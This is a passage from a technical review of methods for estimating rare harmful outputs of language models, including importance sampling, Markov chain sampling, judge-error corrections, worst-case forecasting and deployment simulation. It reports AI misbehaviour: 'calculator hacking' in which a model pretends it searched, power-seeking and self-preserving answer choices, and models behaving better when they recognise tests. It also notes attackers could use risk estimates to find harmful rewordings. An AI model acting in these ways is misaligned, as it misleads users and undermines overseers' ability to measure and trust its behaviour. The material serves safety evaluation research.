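A more serious weakness is that harmful responses may form a separate group. Suppose a model almost always refuses a request, and the severity of its refusals is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It complies once in 100,000 samples, with a severity of around 10. If harm begins at 6, the true risk is one in 100,000, but extrapolating from even a perfect fit to the refusals would give one in a billion. A pool of 10,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing only refusals. In that case, no goodness-of-fit test or change of threshold could reveal the error, because the ratings of refusals don't show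 how often the model complies. If the pool did contain one compliant response, counting would give a risk of one in 10,000, which is ten times too high.

This situation is plausible for language models, since refusing and complying often diverge in the first few words, with few responses in between. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) makes the same argument about forecasts for unseen prompts, such as those in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). If a rare kind of prompt is missing from the evaluation, the forecast can be far too low. An extrapolated prompt risk is therefore best treated as an estimate for only the kinds of response already in the pool.

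### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by making harmful responses common enough to observe. One samples from an altered version of the model that produces them more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability of response x under the target model, whose risk we want to know, and A(x) its probability under the altered model. With k responses from the altered model, the estimate is

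(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · P(x_i)/A(x_i),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the altered model produces a response 5,000 times more often than the target model does, that response counts as only 1/5,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the target model can.

Suppose a prompt has only two harmful responses, X and Y, with a combined probability of one in 10,000. The table compares two altered models that both produce a harmful response about half the time.

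| | Target model | Good altered model | Poor altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of Y | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of X | – | 0.0002 | 0.00004 |
| Weight of Y | – | 0.0002 | 0.8 |

If five of ten responses from the good altered model are harmful, the estimate is 5 · 0.0002/10 = 0.0001, which equals the true risk. With 500 samples, the standard error is 4.5% of the true risk. Counting harmful responses from the target model would take five million samples to be as precise.

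The poor altered model almost never produces Y, which makes up 80% of the risk. In 95% of batches of 500, Y does not appear and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true risk. When Y appears, it usually raises the estimate to about 0.0016, sixteen times the true risk. These errors average out over many batches, but a single batch will probably underestimate the risk. The standard error is 360% of the true risk, hardly better than the 450% from counting harmful responses in 500 samples from the target model.

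Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Relative to the square of the true risk, it is

(1/k) · [(1 − a)/a + D/a],

where a is the altered model's chance of producing a harmful response. D is the χ² divergence between the two models' distributions over harmful responses, which is zero if both produce the various harmful responses in the same proportions. Both altered models in the example have a ≈ 0.5, but D is 0 for the good one and about 3,200 for the poor one. Making harm more common therefore helps only if the altered model keeps roughly the target model's mix of harmful responses.

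Long responses make this harder because the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios between the two models. If the target model gives each token a probability 10% higher than the altered model does, the weight of a 100-token response is about 14,000.

A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is small when a few weights w dominate the sum. In the example, every batch without Y passes this check perfectly because all its harmful responses have the same weight. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to guide training but warn that it can't show whether the altered model has missed some kinds of harmful response.

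### The results of Angell and colleagues

Angell and colleagues alter the model by shifting its internal activations so that it refuses less often, which requires no retraining. To limit the weights, they can mix the altered model's probabilities with the target model's at each token, which caps how much one token can add to the weight. They can also switch back to the target model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens don't affect the weight.

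The ideal altered model would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target model, but building it would require already knowing the prompt risk. Angell and colleagues instead generated responses with random settings for the strength of the shift, the amount of mixing and the switching point, then used the reweighted harmful responses to select the combination closest to this ideal. They chose one combination for each model, using 10% of the prompts, and applied it to all 313.

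With 1,000 samples per prompt, the estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless prompts for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

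These comparisons provide little evidence about risks below one in 10,000, because they exclude prompts with a count of zero harmful responses, and one harmful response in 10,000 is compatible with risks that differ by a factor of 220. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. No count could confirm such a number, and an altered model that misses the most likely harmful responses would also produce very low estimates.

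The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models. Finding a good alteration requires examples of harmful responses, which may be hard to obtain when they are very rare.

### Testing estimates at one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events whose probability they could calculate another way. In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing in a response of up to 50 tokens. The model computes that token's probability at every position, even when the software draws a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over ordinary responses, gives an accurate reference value even if the token appears in none of them.

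Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains an altered copy of the model. Each step samples from the copy and adjusts its parameters to make the event more likely, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven.

In tests on GPT-2 Small with 50-token responses, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ to within a factor of ten of the reference value in 95% of runs. Counting needed about 92 million samples. Even after including the compute used to train the copy, counting took about 950 times as much compute as the method.

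Events that can happen in many ways were harder to estimate. Among events that required three tokens to appear in any order, the rarest had a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and the saving in computation for that event was only 11-fold, counting training. For the four more common events of this kind, training took more computation than it saved.

Harmful responses are even harder to target, because no single token probability measures harm. Training would need a stand-in, such as a feature that harmful responses share. Yang and colleagues argue that the stand-in must not leave out an important kind of harmful response, because the trained copy of the model would then rarely produce it. They add that the stand-in can include many harmless responses, since this only wastes samples.

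### Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach the tail by repeatedly editing a response. For responses of equal length, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sample a response and measure its severity s.
2. Cut it at a random token and let the model write a new ending.
3. If the new severity s′ is higher, keep the new version. Otherwise keep it with probability e^(β(s′ − s)), and return to the old version if it fails.
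4. Repeat many times, with several values of β.
5. Combine all the samples, reweighting them to undo the preference for high severity.

With β = 1, the chain accepts a change that lowers the severity by one point 37% of the time, so it drifts towards severe responses but can still return to milder ones. In the long run, each response appears in proportion to P(x) · e^(βs). This is the same distribution as the ideal solution of KL-penalized training with λ = 1/β. The procedure needs only the scores and the ability to continue a partial response, not the model's weights.

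Dorman and colleagues tested the Markov chain method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. They estimated how often its continuations of one story opening were unusually hard to read, or had an unusually high or low probability under the model. They generated about 400 million tokens each with the Markov chain and with ordinary sampling. The chain's estimates reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than those from ordinary sampling, and had much narrower relative intervals in the tails. Some tail estimates still changed by nearly their full size when the chains ran twice as long, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

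The method also produces examples that people can read. Many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned some of them a high probability even though nothing similar occurs in its training data.

A separate group of harmful responses is a problem for this method too. If harmful and harmless responses diverge in the opening words, only a cut near the beginning can lead from one to the other. The model then writes an almost entirely new response, which is rarely harmful. When most responses show no trace of the property of interest, Dorman and colleagues therefore advise using a score that varies smoothly. Yang and colleagues applied the Markov chain to their token events and found it accurate for moderately rare events. It found no occurrences of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the compute of their own method.

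A related approach writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, if a tenth of responses reach the first of five severity levels, and a tenth of the responses at each level reach the next, then one response in 100,000 reaches the fifth. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to rare prompts instead of rare responses. The approach also needs intermediate levels that lead towards the harmful group.

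### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose one response in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. A million responses would then include about ten harmful ones and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Even if the judge flags every harmful response, about 99% of its flags are false and the prompt risk is about 100 times the true rate of harm. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

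In general, if θ is the true rate of harm, r is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f is its false-alarm rate, then

prompt risk = r · θ + f · (1 − θ).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to content on Pinterest and concludes that false alarms matter more than misses when violations are rare. Misses can at most reduce the estimate to zero, while false alarms can multiply it many times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 10%. The rate measured with this judge is too high whenever the true rate is below 75%.

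Solving the formula for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction,

θ = (prompt risk − f)/(r − f).

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates r and f from a small set of responses with human labels, which is not enough when harm is rare. In the example, f is 0.001 and θ is 0.00001, so f must be known to within 1% just to bring the standard error of the correction down to θ. That takes about ten million labelled harmless responses. The labelled responses should also come from the same prompt and model, because a judge may make more mistakes on borderline text than on the clear cases in a typical test set.

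Reviewing only the flagged responses takes people far less work. In the example, they would read about 1,010 responses out of a million and find the ten harmful ones. Dobi and colleagues do something similar when their measured rate jumps. They rerun the labelling and send experts the flagged items that most influence the estimate.

Such a review is especially important with importance sampling, where a false alarm can have far more weight than a truly harmful response. The good altered model in the earlier example gives harmless responses half the probability that the target model does, so they have a weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a harmful response. One false alarm in a batch of 500 adds 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true risk. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 22% of batches would contain at least one false alarm. Reading the flagged responses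 with the largest weights first would catch these errors.

For 82% of the prompts, Angell and colleagues' judge flagged none of the 10,000 responses sampled from Olmo-3-7B for each prompt. If false alarms were equally likely on every prompt, their rate on Olmo's responses could be at most about 2 in 100,000. The rate may be higher for other models, and an average of 1.3 false alarms per 10,000 responses would be enough to produce at least one flag on about 74% of prompts, the share found for Llama-3.1-8B, even if no response were harmful. The paper's examples include responses that comply with harmful requests, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could account for some of the prompts with only one or two flags.

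A judge can also miss most of the harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in transaction agents and flagged nothing in one set of data. Zero flags in 10,000 responses limit the prompt risk to 3 in 10,000 if the judge catches every harmful response, but only to 15 in 10,000 if it catches one in five. Without independent human labels to measure how much the judge misses, zero flags put no limit on the true rate, and no correction can recover it.

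## Estimating the worst case over many prompts

Prompt risk describes a single prompt, but a deployed model answers millions of different ones. Suppose a model has a prompt risk of zero on 1,000 evaluation prompts and 10% on one other. Its average risk is about one in 10,000, a thousand times lower than its risk on the dangerous prompt. A second model with a risk of one in 10,000 on every prompt has the same average. Sending each prompt once would hardly distinguish the two models, since the chance of at least one harmful response is about 10% for both. But someone who sends the dangerous prompt to the first model 20 times has an 88% chance of getting a harmful response, compared with 0.2% for any prompt sent 20 times to the second model.

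### The worst of n prompts

Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ. If users send n prompts drawn independently from the same distribution, all n have a risk of at most τ with probability F(τ)^n. The chance that the worst prompt exceeds τ is therefore

1 − F(τ)^n.

In the example, one prompt in 1,001 has a risk above 5%, so F(0.05) is about 0.999. A test with 100 random prompts would include a dangerous one about 10% of the time. With 1,000 prompts the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.9%. A small evaluation can therefore include no dangerous prompts even when one is almost certain to appear in deployment.

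Small risks add up over many prompts even when no single prompt is dangerous, so a forecast should cover both the total risk and the risk from the worst prompt.

### Extrapolating to deployment volume

The formula needs F(τ) near 1, where a small evaluation has few prompts or none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and two research institutes, extrapolates the upper tail of prompt risk as follows:

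1. Draw m evaluation prompts from the distribution expected in deployment, and estimate each prompt's risk p.
2. Convert each risk to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A risk of one in a million becomes −2.6, a risk of 1% becomes −1.5, and a risk of 50% becomes 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log(fraction) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
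5. For n deployment prompts, find the score at which the line gives a fraction of 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign on b.)
6. Convert that score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n prompts.

Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a risk of at least one in a million, and the riskiest has a risk of one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

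| Number of prompts | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 15 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces the number of zeros by a third, from 6 to 4, then to about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The forecast is sensitive to the highest measured risks. If the riskiest evaluation prompt had a risk of one in 3,200 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be one in 16, and if it had a risk of one in 32,000, one in 340.

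The straight line is an assumption that holds if the scores have an exponential upper tail. Jones and colleagues justify it partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the scores were normally distributed, the line would overestimate the risk of the worst prompt.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. They usually measured the probability that the model being evaluated would give one fixed harmful sentence, to avoid sampling responses. They compared their method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

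| Quantity forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the remaining forecasts missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The probabilities were so small that the absolute errors still averaged less than 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit, so it errs more often on the cautious side.

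A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku used sampled responses and counted any that contained a keyword for the dangerous information. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. The risks in this test were much larger, which left less room to overestimate them, since a forecast can overestimate a risk of 50% by at most a factor of two. When no evaluation prompt had a risk above 50% but a deployment prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

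Sampling adds another source of error, because the method selects the highest estimates. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true risk of 0.1%, and we sample 100 responses to each. About five prompts will produce two or more harmful responses by chance, so the highest estimate will be at least 2%, twenty times the true risk. Resampling the top prompts before fitting the line would remove most of this bias.

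Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The error for the worst system prompt was 0.06. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work, however, and none of the tests covered a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating across six powers of ten, twice as many as in the largest test.

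### Rewording the same request

Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to study how prompt risk varies with wording. The model Grok-3 reworded 309 of the StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to get around safety training. For each model, the table shows the risk of one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, and of its riskiest rewording.

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
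|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours ones that are too high, but fresh samples confirmed the effect. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

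Some rewordings also changed the request slightly. One original asked for help using a credit card dispute to trick a shop, while the rewording omitted the trick and asked how to proceed legally. Even so, the shifts are large enough that the risk of one wording is a poor guide to the risk of the request.

Combining the 309 requests with 25 rewordings gave 7,725 prompts. Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of them to an evaluation set and the rest to a simulated deployment. They used the distribution of estimated risks in the evaluation set as F and calculated 1 − F(τ)^n for several thresholds τ. The results closely matched those from the simulated deployment.

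This is an easier test than forecasting new requests, because the held-out prompts were new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. With 25 rewordings per request, the chance that none of a particular request's rewordings falls in that set is about one in 7,500. Putting all of a request's rewordings in the same set would test whether the estimates carry over to new topics.

The calculation also doesn't extrapolate. If no evaluation prompt exceeds a threshold, it gives a probability of zero for every n. But finding none among about 2,300 independent prompts is compatible with a true share of up to 0.13%, and at that share about seven of the 5,400 held-out prompts would exceed the threshold. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates of the risk of harm into the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extends the tail beyond the measured values.

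### Searching the space of prompts

One can estimate the chance that a random prompt leads to a rare output, instead of estimating the risk of each prompt separately. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem, estimating how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token. Their models had one to four layers and always produced the most likely next token. They drew each input token independently at random, for example from the words of English text.

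The true probabilities came from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. The selected tokens each appeared between once in a billion and once in 100,000 inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens.

Their importance-sampling methods change the inputs, not the model, to make the target token more common. One uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. Another edits one token at a time in a Markov chain, so it can find tokens that matter in combination. Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, while the Markov chain worked better on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

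Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability without finding any input that produces the target token. They split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and combined every observed first part with every observed second part. With n inputs, this gives n² artificial states, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

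Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, but it fails when suitable inputs are too hard to find. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can calculate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A method that estimates probabilities without needing example inputs could therefore be useful for behaviour with well-hidden triggers.

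Eshra and colleagues list several 2026 successors. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in Language Models* and *Measuring nines of reliability* also study rare outcomes over a distribution of inputs. The second uses grade-school mathematics benchmarks that models have almost saturated. Others use a model's internal representations to guide the estimate. Eshra and colleagues object that such methods typically cover only specific features of the output or require access to the model's internals.

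### Reaching severe behaviour in steps

RareTrap, the method that Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, needs only prompts and responses. It multiplies the chances of reaching successive severity levels:

P(severe) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(severe | last level),

where P(B | A) is the chance of B among cases where A holds. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and convert them into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the token representations of a small "surrogate" language model.
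2. Repeat this for 1,000 prompts, send them to the target model and measure the severity of each response.
3. Set the first threshold so that 10% of the responses reach it, and keep those 100 prompts.
4. Change the numbers behind the kept prompts slightly to produce 900 new ones. If a new prompt's response falls below the threshold, reject it and count the previous prompt again.
5. Set the next threshold at the top 10% of this group, and repeat until the threshold would reach the target severity. The last factor is the fraction of the final group that reaches the target.

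For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with medium reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. A tenth of the first prompts produced at least 492 tokens. The next thresholds were 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the final group reached 6,000. The estimated probability is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about one in 4,300. The run used 3,700 responses, in which ordinary sampling would have found fewer than one such response on average. If the samples at each level were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 17%, and ordinary sampling would need roughly 140,000 responses to match it. The actual error is probably larger, because prompts made by small changes to the same starting prompt tend to behave alike.

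These probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, so they do not show how often real users would encounter the behaviour, as Eshra and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution and therefore the result. Qwen3.8-27B produced extremely repetitive output on 5% of prompts with one surrogate and on 0.09% with another. Across ten open models tested with the same surrogate, the estimated chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100%, so the method can compare models on a common set of prompts.

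The study covers only two behaviours, very long output and repetitive output. Length suits the method because a response of 1,000 tokens is a step towards one of 6,000. There may be no such steps towards harmful output if a model either refuses or complies. Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with ordinary sampling in four settings and found agreement in all four, but they did not check estimates of much smaller probabilities.

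### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to past conversations can use more realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had an unreleased model write the next response. Another model checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the release, they ran the same checks on real traffic to measure how accurate the predictions had been.

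Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others. The median error, a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is more informative.

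Assuming that each rate would stay the same was a strong alternative to the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and was no better on average. It did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, although developers don't know in advance which rates will change.

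The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

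The method measures rare events poorly. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest a form of importance sampling that draws risky conversations more often.

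The simulation also measures an average over conversations. Because it samples only one response to each, a small risk on every prompt can produce the same result as a large risk on a few. Sampling more responses to the conversations that look most dangerous would give estimates of their individual risks, which are inputs to the worst-case formula.

### What breaks a forecast

All these forecasts depend on the prompts used to make them. A change in the prompts users send can make a forecast of the worst case wrong, even if the change in average risk is too small to notice. Suppose one prompt in a million has a risk of 10% and the rest have none. Among 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one dangerous prompt is about 10%. If a new product feature makes such prompts 50 times more common, that chance rises to 99%, while the average risk rises only from 0.1 in a million to 5 in a million.

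Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system's instructions may explain part of this. When they repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. The old conversations were still informative about common misbehaviour, but they can't show how people will use abilities that models did not have at the time.

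The formula 1 − F(τ)^n assumes that prompts are drawn at random, but attackers choose their prompts and can learn from each response to move towards riskier ones. In the opening example, an attacker who finds the one dangerous prompt has a 10% chance of success on every attempt, however rare the prompt is among ordinary users. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. Angell and colleagues point out that an attacker could use estimates of prompt risk to find rewordings that bring a model closer to a harmful response.

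Developers can search for dangerous prompts themselves, a practice called red-teaming. The search may find failures that no user would trigger and may miss others, so it doesn't measure how likely a failure is, but it does test the assumption that dangerous prompts will arrive only by chance.

A forecast can also fail if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves on one real prompt in 1,000, but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of test prompts. The measured rate would be one in 100,000, which is 100 times too low, and sampling more test prompts would not correct the error.

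Current models can easily recognize conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every group of conventional tests as evaluations. OpenAI reports that the model gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. These figures measure what GPT-5.2 can detect when asked, and a later model may notice differences that it missed.

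Wu and Hilton discuss a more ambitious check for models that behave well only during testing. Evaluators would define a distribution of inputs so broad that every input the model might receive in deployment has at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not satisfy it by accident. Their experiments estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for single tokens from small models.
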